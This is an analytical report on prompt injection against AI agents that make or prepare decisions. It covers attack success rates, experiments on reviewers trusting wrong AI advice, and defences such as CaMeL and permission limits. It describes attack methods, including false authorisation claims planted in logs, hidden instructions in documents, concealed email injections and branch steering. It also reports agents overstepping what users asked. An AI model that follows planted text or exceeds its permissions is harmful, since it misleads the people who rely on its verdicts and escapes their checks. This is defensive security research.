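After Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1, a commentator who reviews such documents in detail wrote that prompt injection was "approaching solved". He thought that "defense is beating offense here" and that users could in practice assume their agents were safe, except when the older model took over. But he cautioned that an attack success rate of 0.1% is still very different from zero when an attacker can try a thousand times, and he was unsure the results would hold up against attackers who adapt.

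David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he thinks engineers can only reduce the risk of prompt injection, not eliminate it. Dziemian and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from attacks that worked across many models, and call for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model.

The two sides disagree less than it appears, because someone can believe that no model will ever be immune and still expect successful attacks to become rare enough to ignore. They mainly disagree about what happens when attackers try harder. In one relevant comparison, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with both of Gray Swan's automated attackers, keeping the model and the 40 coding scenarios the same. The first attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%.

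This is a strong argument against calling the problem solved on the basis of any single low number, but it is weaker evidence of how well criminals will do. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker on the same scenarios it was tested on. As Anthropic points out, a real attacker usually knows little about the target and risks detection with every attempt. Willison, who has been pessimistic about prompt injection for years, now thinks the labs' training makes attacks much harder.

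Leading models now seem likely to resist commands that a stranger plants in a web page. There is less reason for optimism when attackers can practise on a copy of the system, and little when the attack relies on false claims that the model has no means of checking. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof concerned two situations that look identical to the agent, which no amount of training can teach it to tell apart.

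### Do tests of actions predict verdict attacks?

Nearly all these figures measure action attacks. In 39 of the competition's 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken a particular action, and Gray Swan's benchmark concentrates on irreversible harm such as stolen data or unintended payments. Testers focus on actions because they are easier to verify than corrupted judgments. A tester can confirm that an agent paid a stranger, but a model might have graded a doubtful loan "low risk" even without an attack.

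A few of the computer-use tasks come close to asking for a verdict, because they involved moderation dashboards and approval workflows where the agent gives its judgement by clicking a button. A model that has learned to ignore commands in outside text should presumably ignore "approve this" as well as "send money". Canale's tests support this, since plain commands did not make Gemini 4 close any alerts.

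But false explanations fooled Gemini 4 in 17% of cases, while the two versions of Gemini 4 on PromptArmor's list failed in 2.4% and 4.3% of cases. The tests differ in too many ways for a firm comparison, and Canale's sample was small. Still, the higher failure rate for false explanations is what one would expect if tests of models' actions make them look safer than they are when they make judgments.

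According to Anthropic's card, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Opus 5. But in a separate audit of the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, Anthropic found it somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Intruders can write false claims of this kind in a log to excuse an attack. The audit was mainly about misuse, so the result may not apply to text in a document, but together the findings suggest that a model can get better at ignoring injected instructions while becoming more likely to accept unverified factual claims.

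*The Attacker Moves Second* includes one experiment that resembles a verdict attack. It tested Data Sentinel, a defence designed to detect when outside text has diverted a model from its task. The researchers diverted a model from judging the mood of a text to judging whether it was spam, and vice versa. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence, and Data Sentinel never detected the attack. The output was still a label in the expected format, so nothing about it looked wrong.

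Some safeguards that work against action attacks also don't help here. Anthropic's second layer blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, but an adviser that only writes a risk grade takes no action to block. The only protection left is the model's own judgement and whatever the incoming filter catches.

To measure a verdict attack properly, a tester has to give the model the same file many times, with and without the planted text. Suppose the model approves a borderline loan in 30 of 100 runs without the text and in 45 of 100 with it. The attack has raised the approval rate by 15 percentage points, although each approval looks reasonable on its own. Several of the medical studies made this kind of comparison. Developers' published figures would be far more useful to banks and hospitals if they included such comparisons too.

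### Which model is actually running

A low attack success rate against a leading model helps only the organisations that use that model, and many have reasons to use another. Older and smaller models cost less, which matters to a team with thousands of alerts a day, and an institution that has spent months validating one model may be slow to replace it. Few organisations disclose which model makes or prepares their decisions, so it is not publicly known how often those in lending, medicine or security use older or smaller ones. PromptArmor's results suggest that the choice of model can matter more than any filter, with attack success rates ranging from 2.4% to 91.4%.

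A model's size and price do not reliably predict how well it resists prompt injection. In the competition, the larger Claude models did better than the smaller ones. In Anthropic's September coding tests the order was reversed. The stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 90.93% against Opus 5.

Resistance also depends on a model's settings. When Sonnet 5 answered without first reasoning step by step, the stronger attacker's success rate rose from 19.47% to 40.30%. Turning off reasoning saves time and money, which may tempt operators of systems that handle many simple cases. With reasoning off, the injection filter lowered the rate only to 37.51%, though it had cut Fable 5.1's rate by more than three quarters.

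## Whether human review catches a manipulated recommendation

A loan officer, doctor or security analyst can catch a manipulated recommendation only if they see the case, see the original evidence as well as the model's account of it, have the time and skill to judge that evidence, and are willing to overrule the model. A common defence of AI-assisted decisions is that fooling the model achieves nothing by itself because a person has the last word, but this defence fails if any one of those conditions is not met.

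### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers have tested reviewers' willingness to overrule the AI more directly than the other conditions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

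Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. For prompt injection, though, good advice is the right comparison, because a successful attack replaces good advice with bad.

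An earlier mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build their trust, and then 40 more, 12 of them wrong. Experienced radiologists did better than novices but still got most of the 12 wrong. The suggestions came from the researchers, who presented them as a new AI product's output.

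In security, the best evidence comes from Microsoft, which tested its own product for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) compared 52 analysts who worked unaided with 56 who saw the agent's verdict and could read its explanation. Each analyst judged a set of 25 real emails. One malicious email in each set carried a false "not malicious" verdict, with an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while unaided analysts missed 17%.

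False accusations had no significant effect. Analysts apparently investigated when the agent reported a threat and were less careful when it said "not malicious", which is the verdict an intruder wants. Their trust was reasonable on average, because Bono had told them that "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, and in each queue 19 of the 20 were.

The table compares these results with those for a dermatology task in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026).

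| Participants and task | Comparison | Score in comparison | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, written cases | Error-free advice | 84.9% | 73.3% (half the cases had errors) |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Professionals, dermatology | No advice | 51.0% | 43.9% |
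| Security analysts, malicious emails | No advice | 83% | 54% |

The dermatology result is fairly reassuring. Participants who would have been right without the AI kept their correct answer about 85% of the time.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI image model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists adopted a harmful error from it in 12 of those 120, or 10%. This rate is more relevant to an attack than the 0.2% rate across all observations, because an attacker makes the advice wrong on purpose.

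No comparable experiment seems to have given fraud investigators or loan officers deliberately wrong advice from a language model. The closest study is *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which examined an agent's written reasons for departing from a fraud classifier's score. It found that coherent explanations created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

### What carries over to prompt injection

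None of these experiments used prompt injection, but the reviewer faces much the same problem, because a wrong recommendation with a plausible reason looks the same whether a model's mistake or an attacker caused it. Bono's borrowed explanations are probably close to what a competent attacker would try to produce.

Real reviewers may do worse than the participants did. The share of wrong advice ranged from about 2% in the pathology trial to half in the Pakistani one, whereas a loan officer might see hundreds of sound recommendations before a manipulated one. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), people, not all of them professional analysts, sorted simulated security alerts with an AI's help. Those who saw a run of correct recommendations early on often came to accept nearly everything, while those who saw early errors stayed sceptical even after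 the system improved. Participants were also more likely to accept recommendations that were worded assertively, and an injection may be able to influence the wording.

There are also reasons to expect reviewers to do better in practice. Doctors have more at stake with a real patient than with a written case, and some attacks are easy to spot. For example, Hauke and colleagues found that the model's answer often revealed one of their injections.

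### Checking the source

Many systems cite their sources so that a reviewer can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this kind of checking with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions, saw the model's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answer.

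The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice. The citations mattered most when the physician had been right and the model was wrong. Physicians who found no support in the cited passages kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a passage supported the model kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which citations looked convincing. Still, the citations misled physicians even though nobody had tampered with the passages. An attacker who plants a guideline supplies both the wrong answer and a passage that seems to confirm it.

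Reviewers may do better if they see the evidence without the verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowd workers to check facts in AI-written sentences and varied what an AI assistant showed them. On 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence, showing only search results and quotations raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's own judgment was correct, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, workers did worse than unaided workers on the sentences it got wrong. After workers practised, the quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the verdict and the assistant's confidence, lowered their accuracy.

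An attacker could still influence a reviewer who does not see the model's verdict if the model chose which quotations to show. Giving the reviewer the whole file is safer, but it works only against some attacks. If a business plan contains instructions to the model hidden in white type, an officer who reads the plan sees an ordinary weak application and can reject it on its merits. But an analyst who reads a log entry falsely stating that an administrator approved the activity sees the same lie as the model, and needs to check it against a record that the intruder could not write.

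### When nothing looks wrong

Reviewers usually decide how closely to look based on cues such as an odd phrase or an inconsistent result, and a concealed attack removes those cues. In one scenario from the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, which required attacks to be concealed, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message makes the assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline. The software may keep a full record of the agent's actions, but such records are often too long and complicated for a person to inspect.

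An attacker who wants only to change the verdict has to do almost nothing to hide the manipulation, because "low risk" is one of the answers the reviewer expects. Gaps in a summary are also weak evidence of an attack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or got facts wrong with no attacker involved.

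In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how much a visible cue helps people notice faulty AI output. Thirty-six participants worked through programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the automatic checks. They readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many checked the code, but with general tests that could not have exposed the fault. In earlier interviews, one AI user recalled that a citation to a non-existent article had "snapped me out of it", but a well-made injection contains no such obvious error to alert the reviewer.

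### Approving one action after another

Agents often ask permission before they act. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many of these requests that they approve them without proper thought. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched the requests off, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do.

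Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This is the least informative kind of prompt, so a long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

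Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed each action individually. Others set rules in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for matters such as spending money or deleting files.

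People who set rules mostly chose "ask" and faced about 11 requests, compared with 18 for people who approved every action one by one. The rule-setters blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by about 20 percentage points. Of the 245 unwanted actions they could have stopped, 148 went ahead, including 133 that a person had approved. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the rule-setters had fewer requests to answer. They may have found each action reasonable when they saw it on its own. The agent in this study overreached without an attacker, who could have made its requests more persuasive.

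### Cases that never reach a person

In Bono's trial, Microsoft's product closed the emails it judged harmless, so no analyst looked at them. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts tend to agree with such verdicts and that removing harmless mail from the queue produced about four-fifths of the productivity gain.

Automatically closing the emails an agent judges harmless, and having analysts review only those it flags, is a sensible policy against accidental errors if the agent makes few of them. It is much weaker against an attacker who writes emails to be judged harmless, because when the injection works, the email isn't flagged and no analyst sees it. Analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the emails the agent had wrongly cleared, whereas automatic closure would have caught none.

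An organisation can seldom have people review every case, so it has to choose which closed cases a person will reopen. If the model also determines that choice, for example through the confidence level it outputs, an injection that changes the verdict may also keep the case from reaching a reviewer.

### Review that does not depend on the model's account

Human review can still be a strong safeguard when the reviewer has another way to reach the answer. One simple method is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the measures known to reduce over-reliance, but it may not be enough if people can then change their answers. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first, and many gave up a correct answer afterwards. A hospital could instead record the first answer and send any disagreement with the model to a second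 doctor, who sees the patient's file but neither opinion.

Warnings can help as well. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1 to 14 points. The researchers altered only the advice. If an attacker altered the patient's record and the three models read it too, they might all rate the bad advice green.

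A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers read the same summary. Suppose two analysts each miss 46% of false all-clears. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 21% (0.46²). If the same misleading sentence fools them both, the joint miss rate stays close to 46%, and each may check less carefully because the other must also sign off.

#### A month of loan applications

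Suppose, as an invented example, that a bank receives 1,000 loan applications in a month and its model recommends approving 400. Twenty of those 400 are weak applications that contain a successful prompt injection. An officer who reads only the model's summary spends three minutes on each application and might catch one of the 20 attacks. If the officer instead reads the file before seeing the recommendation, each application takes half an hour, and the officer might catch 16.

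| What the officers read | Hours | Attacks caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every summary | 50 | 1 of 20 |
| Every file | 500 | 16 of 20 |
| The 400 files recommended for approval, and summaries of the rest | 230 | 16 of 20 |
| 100 files chosen at random, and summaries of the rest | 95 | 2.5 of 20 |

The bank saves more than half of the reading time by concentrating on approvals, because attackers want their loan applications approved. A security team can likewise concentrate on closed alerts, since its attackers want their alerts closed, but it saves less time because the large majority of alerts are closed.

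Random audits catch few of the attacked files, but they can reveal an attack at lower cost than the other methods in the table. Each of the 20 attacked files has an 8% chance of being sampled and caught, so the bank has an 81% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.92²⁰). Catching one is enough to justify searching the other files. The sample has to be random because an attacker could learn to avoid a fixed rule such as "check all loans above £50,000".

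The four-in-five rate is too high for cases where the owner has put a convincing lie in plain sight. For some lies, the best check requires no reading. When an invoice asks for payment to a new account, a clerk can call the supplier on the number in the original contract to confirm the account. The number must not come from the invoice or the model's summary. This check takes no special skill and works even if an attacker controls everything the model writes, but it requires an honest person at the other end who knows the answer. A bank can call a café chain to check that it buys 40% of a bakery's bread, but nobody can confirm the bakery's sales for next year.

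## Designs that limit what injected text can change

Neither models nor human reviewers catch every injection, so many security engineers now assume that some will succeed and try to limit the damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software around the model enforces this limit, so the protection still works when an attacker has completely fooled the model. This approach works much better against action attacks than against verdict attacks.

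### Permissions, limits and fixed answers

The oldest measure is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. An agent that sorts invoices has to read them and record a category, but it doesn't need to see the payroll or send email. Such a limit would have stopped Costello's attack on ServiceNow's agents.

Where an agent does need a dangerous permission, software called a reference monitor can check each use of it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists the three classic requirements for a reference monitor: every action must pass through it, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. A payment limit meets all three easily. A rule such as "at most £500 a day, and only to approved payees" takes a few lines of code, and text in an invoice cannot change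 its result. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain described by Mao and colleagues, includes spending limits and a way to revoke an agent's authority.

Rules are harder to write for an agent whose work varies. In Progent, a system from 2025, a language model drafts rules for each task and ordinary software checks every tool call against them. Progent's designers reported that it cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% of test cases. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar products, repeated the test using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the rules. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases with no defence and in 4.2% with Progent.

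They then wrote an attack aimed at the model that drafts the rules. It succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, possibly because the wording meant to mislead that model was less persuasive to the agent. One handwritten attack on one weak model is limited evidence, but filters and special training have often failed this kind of test. However, the protection reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

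Designers can also use software to force a model's answer into a set form, such as a date, a number or one of five categories. This stops a planted sentence from passing through one model's answer into another model's context. A bank could protect the model that drafts its offer letters by giving it a risk grade from 1 to 5 instead of a summary. But planted text may still make the grade wrong, just as planted log entries led Pandey and Bhujang's model to choose the wrong prepared answer.

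### Six patterns for building an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to combine such restrictions.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of fixed actions and never sees their results | Which action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside material | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
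| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer; software or another model combines the answers | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | A planner with tools never sees outside text; a reader without tools extracts values from it | The extracted values |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, and software runs it | The values the program handles |
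| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's text once the model has turned it into a query | The query |

The paper applies these patterns to ten example applications. It argues for each design but does not measure any of them.

The closest example to a loan or insurance decision is a tool for screening CVs. In the naive design, one model reads all the CVs together, so hidden text in one can promote its author and discredit other candidates. In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each CV and fills in fields such as years of experience, and software ranks the results. Hidden text can still raise its author's score, but it no longer affects the scores of other candidates. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could achieve the same by sending an especially good-looking CV.

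Map-reduce is somewhat useful to a recruiter. It helps a bank less if the bank assesses each loan application separately, because there are no other applicants to protect and only the applicant's own score matters.

A medical chatbot might summarise a patient's symptoms, get a diagnosis from a doctor or a database, and explain it to the patient. The designer can restrict the summary to a form with no free text, so that nothing the patient types can carry instructions into the explanation. But the form needs a box for every relevant symptom, and a patient can still tick the wrong boxes.

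### How CaMeL works

The best-known complete design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025. It combines the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, with a record of where each piece of data came from.

1. The planner, a model that sees the employee's request and a description of the tools but not the invoice, writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the details and make the payment.
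2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a detail from the invoice, the interpreter sends the text to the reader, a second model with no tools. The reader returns a value, such as £2,300, which the planner never sees.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels.
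5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the organisation's rules.

A command hidden in the invoice reaches only the reader, so it cannot add a second payment to the program. It could still make the reader return the wrong amount or account number, which the labels are meant to address. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. To comply, the program must take the amount from the purchase order and the account from the company's supplier records, so the invoice no longer determines who is paid.

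Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The injections it was designed to stop all failed. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which many banks would consider reasonable for protecting payments.

### What tests in 2026 added

The small loss of completed tasks depended on the test suite. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a website might email the agent a one-time code halfway through a purchase. On these tasks, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. GPT-4o with no defence completed 53%.

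Some of the same researchers designed DRIFT, which starts with a plan but can approve changes to it. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases.

Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. This put CaMeL at a disadvantage, because it relies on the user to approve actions that outside text has to determine. But frequent approval requests would bring back approval fatigue. CaMeL's score of zero also matters less to an insurer that puts thousands of claims through the same steps than to someone who wants a general assistant.

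*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so its programs have to cover whatever might appear there. They averaged about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. The paper's headline result is that the system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts at each task. At the first attempt, the protected version completed 28% of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed.

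#### When agents pass work to each other

A system can be insecure even when CaMeL protects every agent in it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built such a system with one agent to read a database of job applicants, one to send messages and one to coordinate the other two. The coordinator copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the entire request as trusted, followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

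Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send instructions and data to each other separately, with the labels attached to the data. They tested the fix on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with the fix. The attacks came from a predetermined set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence for the fix than the explanation of why it works.

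On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The fix lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Stronger planners seem to lose less because their plans cover more of what might happen.

#### Checking the whole plan first

CaMeL checks its rules as the program runs, so it may detect a missing approval only at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before the program calls any tool. For example, a security team might require approval from its incident responders before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of its possible states, and a conventional verification tool searches for any path that reaches the disconnection without the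 approval. If the tool finds one, the planner can use that path to repair the program. The method makes cautious assumptions about loops, so it rejects some safe programs.

### Why control of actions does not protect judgements

Suppose the employee instead asks CaMeL to pay the invoice if it looks genuine. The planner cannot read the invoice, so its program has the reader answer yes or no to whether it looks genuine. If the answer is yes, the interpreter pays the amount on the purchase order to the account in the supplier records. Now suppose a supplier who has delivered nothing adds a false statement to the invoice that the warehouse has confirmed delivery. The reader answers yes, and the supplier is paid.

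The payment breaks no rule about recipients or amounts, because both came from the company's own records. The attacker did not add a step either, since the program already contained the payment. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The planner fixes the possible branches, but outside text can still influence which one the program takes.

With more thorough labelling, the interpreter could mark the yes as untrusted and block any payment that depends on it. In practice, CaMeL's tracking has gaps here. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, criticises CaMeL because it can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. *The LLMbda Calculus* also proves what a stricter form of tracking can guarantee.

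Even perfect tracking would not separate honest invoices from manipulated ones. The employee asked for a judgement about the invoice, so every yes depends on it. The label records that the invoice influenced the answer, but not whether the invoice was truthful, so a rule based on the label either blocks both kinds or lets both through. A designer can take the payee from a better source, but the system still has to read the invoice to judge whether it looks genuine.

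According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that affect only text, such as a document that produces a misleading summary. The design patterns paper, which shares three authors with the CaMeL paper, gives the example of an assistant that emails a user's schedule to the user's boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot change who receives the email, but it can change the schedule the boss reads. A loan officer who relies on a model's summary could be misled in the same way. The signed payment mandates that Debi and colleagues tested similarly protected the order but not the choice of product.

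### Protecting the judgement itself

Four measures can reduce what an attacker gains from influencing a verdict. Few studies have tested any of them directly, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning and related experiments.

#### Checking facts at an independent source

Software can check a claimed delivery against the warehouse's records, or a claimed approval against the company's own system. This works only if the attacker cannot write to those records or choose which ones the software checks. The records must also show whether the claim itself is true. If a fraudster quotes a real builder's registration number, the register will show that the builder exists, but not that the builder did the work.

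Foerster and colleagues tested two less demanding substitutes against fake buttons and altered images in web advertisements. One compared what the agent saw on the screen with the page's code, but the attacker could write some of that code too. The other used a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but altered images got past it even when the researchers tuned it to tolerate many false alarms. Because both methods re-examine material the attacker can change, neither provides an independent check.

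Checking a database takes seconds, but checking by phone may take days if nobody answers. Records can also be out of date, and a small firm with few records may wait longest despite having done nothing wrong.

#### Extracting facts before judging them

One model can fill in a form from the file, and a second can make the decision from the form alone. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by having a model extract the data from a tool's output and remove words that might trigger a malicious action. Commands and emotional appeals then have little chance of reaching the model that decides. The medical defence by Sakib and colleagues, which stopped most attacks on exam questions, is the closest there is to a test of this approach on verdicts.

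However, the form does not block false facts. If it has a box for the date of an inspection, it will accept an invented date. The form also excludes true information that nobody anticipated, such as the flood at the bakery, so this measure is hardest on honest people with unusual circumstances.

#### Requiring evidence for a favourable finding

Attackers usually want an approval, so a designer can make approvals harder to justify than refusals. For example, the model might have to quote a passage from the file for every point in an applicant's favour. Ordinary software can confirm that the passage exists, which catches invented quotations but not text an attacker planted in the file. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study trusted misleading citations, which shows that a passage can be plausible and still prove little.

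Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify another weakness, using the example of a tool that recommends products based on customer reviews. Quotations can support claims about a product's qualities, but they may not show why the tool didn't recommend a competitor. They also give the user more to read.

A stronger rule would use labels like CaMeL's to require that every approval cite at least one relevant record the applicant could not have written, such as a tax return obtained directly from the tax authority. Software could enforce this without judging the record's content. The rule would be hardest on new businesses, because they have few such records.

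The labels must also be right. Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of these systems trust whatever the user types. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into a request, the software treats the supplier's words as the employee's.

#### Alarms that cannot clear a case

An organisation can let a model add to its existing checks but not cancel them. Suppose an insurer's fixed rules send some claims to a human reviewer. A one-way alarm lets the model send the reviewer more claims but never remove one the rules selected. An attacker who controls the model completely can stop it from sending extra claims, but the reviewer still sees every claim the rules selected.

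Suppose rules send 60 of every 100 fraudulent claims to a reviewer, and a model that can only add claims flags half of the remaining 40, so the reviewer normally sees 80. Attackers who use injected text to stop the model from flagging any claims would reduce that number to 60. They could reduce it to zero if the model could also clear claims that the rules had selected.

Catching the extra 20 frauds also delays honest claims. If the insurer receives 10,000 honest claims and the model wrongly flags 3% of them, 300 customers will wait longer. Reviewing their claims at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours, and there are 15 false alarms for every additional fraud caught. Someone could also cause disruption by planting text that gets large numbers of files flagged.

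The floor of 60 holds only while the insurer keeps its old rules and its reviewers stay careful. A manager who sees the model perform well may decide that the rules are redundant, and a reviewer may become less careful when the model has flagged nothing.

In a security operations centre, a one-way alarm, which can only add alerts, would lose most of the benefit of using a model. Canale's models saved work by closing false alarms, while a one-way alarm makes the queue longer. As a compromise, a team could let the model close an alert only when a record that the intruder could not have written supports a harmless explanation. Analysts would still have to review every harmless alert whose cause nobody had documented.

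### One insurance claim under two designs

Suppose a homeowner claims £6,400 for a kitchen damaged by a leaking pipe. The policy covers sudden leaks, but this one had lasted months. The homeowner altered the plumber's report to say the pipe burst overnight, and added a false statement that the insurer's assessor had inspected the damage and approved the claim.

In a design with few restrictions, one model reads the whole file, searches the insurer's records, decides the claim and can pay up to £10,000. It treats the report as true and pays within minutes. Different planted text might have made it change the bank account or include another customer's details in its reply.

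A strict design divides the work:

1. Ordinary software confirms that the policy is active, applies its payment limit and fixes the payee as the account the insurer has already verified.
2. A reader without tools fills in a separate form for each document, recording dates, costs, the cause of the damage and any inspection the document mentions.
3. Software searches the insurer's own records for the inspection and finds none. An employee calls the plumber on a number from a trade register and asks about the cause.
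4. One model compares the forms with the policy, and another reads the original file for signs of fraud. Either can raise an alarm, but neither can approve the claim.
5. A claims handler reads the file and the results of the checks before deciding.

| | Loose design | Strict design |
|---|---|---|
| Can the text change the payee? | Yes | No |
| Can it expose another customer's file? | Yes | No, because the models that read the claim have no access to other files |
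| Does the false inspection help the claim? | Probably | No, because the insurer's records contradict it |
| Does the false cause help the claim? | Probably | Only if the plumber confirms the lie or the insurer skips the call |
| How long does an honest customer wait? | Minutes | Perhaps several days |

An insurer using the strict design can still pay a fraudulent claim. If the plumber is the homeowner's friend and repeats the story on the phone, the handler may have no reason to doubt it. But the homeowner no longer gains an advantage by writing to a machine and now needs an accomplice, as in ordinary insurance fraud.

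If the insurer receives 1,000 such claims a month and each takes an extra 40 minutes of staff time, the strict design adds about 670 hours of work a month. The insurer might therefore reserve it for claims above £1,000 and let software pay smaller ones that meet fixed rules. Some fraudsters would learn to claim £990, so the insurer would have to set the threshold low enough that it could afford to pay many fraudulent claims just below it.

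## Legal duties and who bears the loss

The strict design for insurance claims adds hundreds of hours of work a month, so whether an insurer is willing to adopt it depends partly on what the law requires and on who pays when a less strict one fails. The European Union has written security duties for some AI systems, but the most relevant of these do not apply yet. When a shopping agent makes a payment its user did not want, American and British law may put the loss on the customer, the bank or the merchant, and lawyers disagree about which.

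### Oversight and resilience under the EU AI Act

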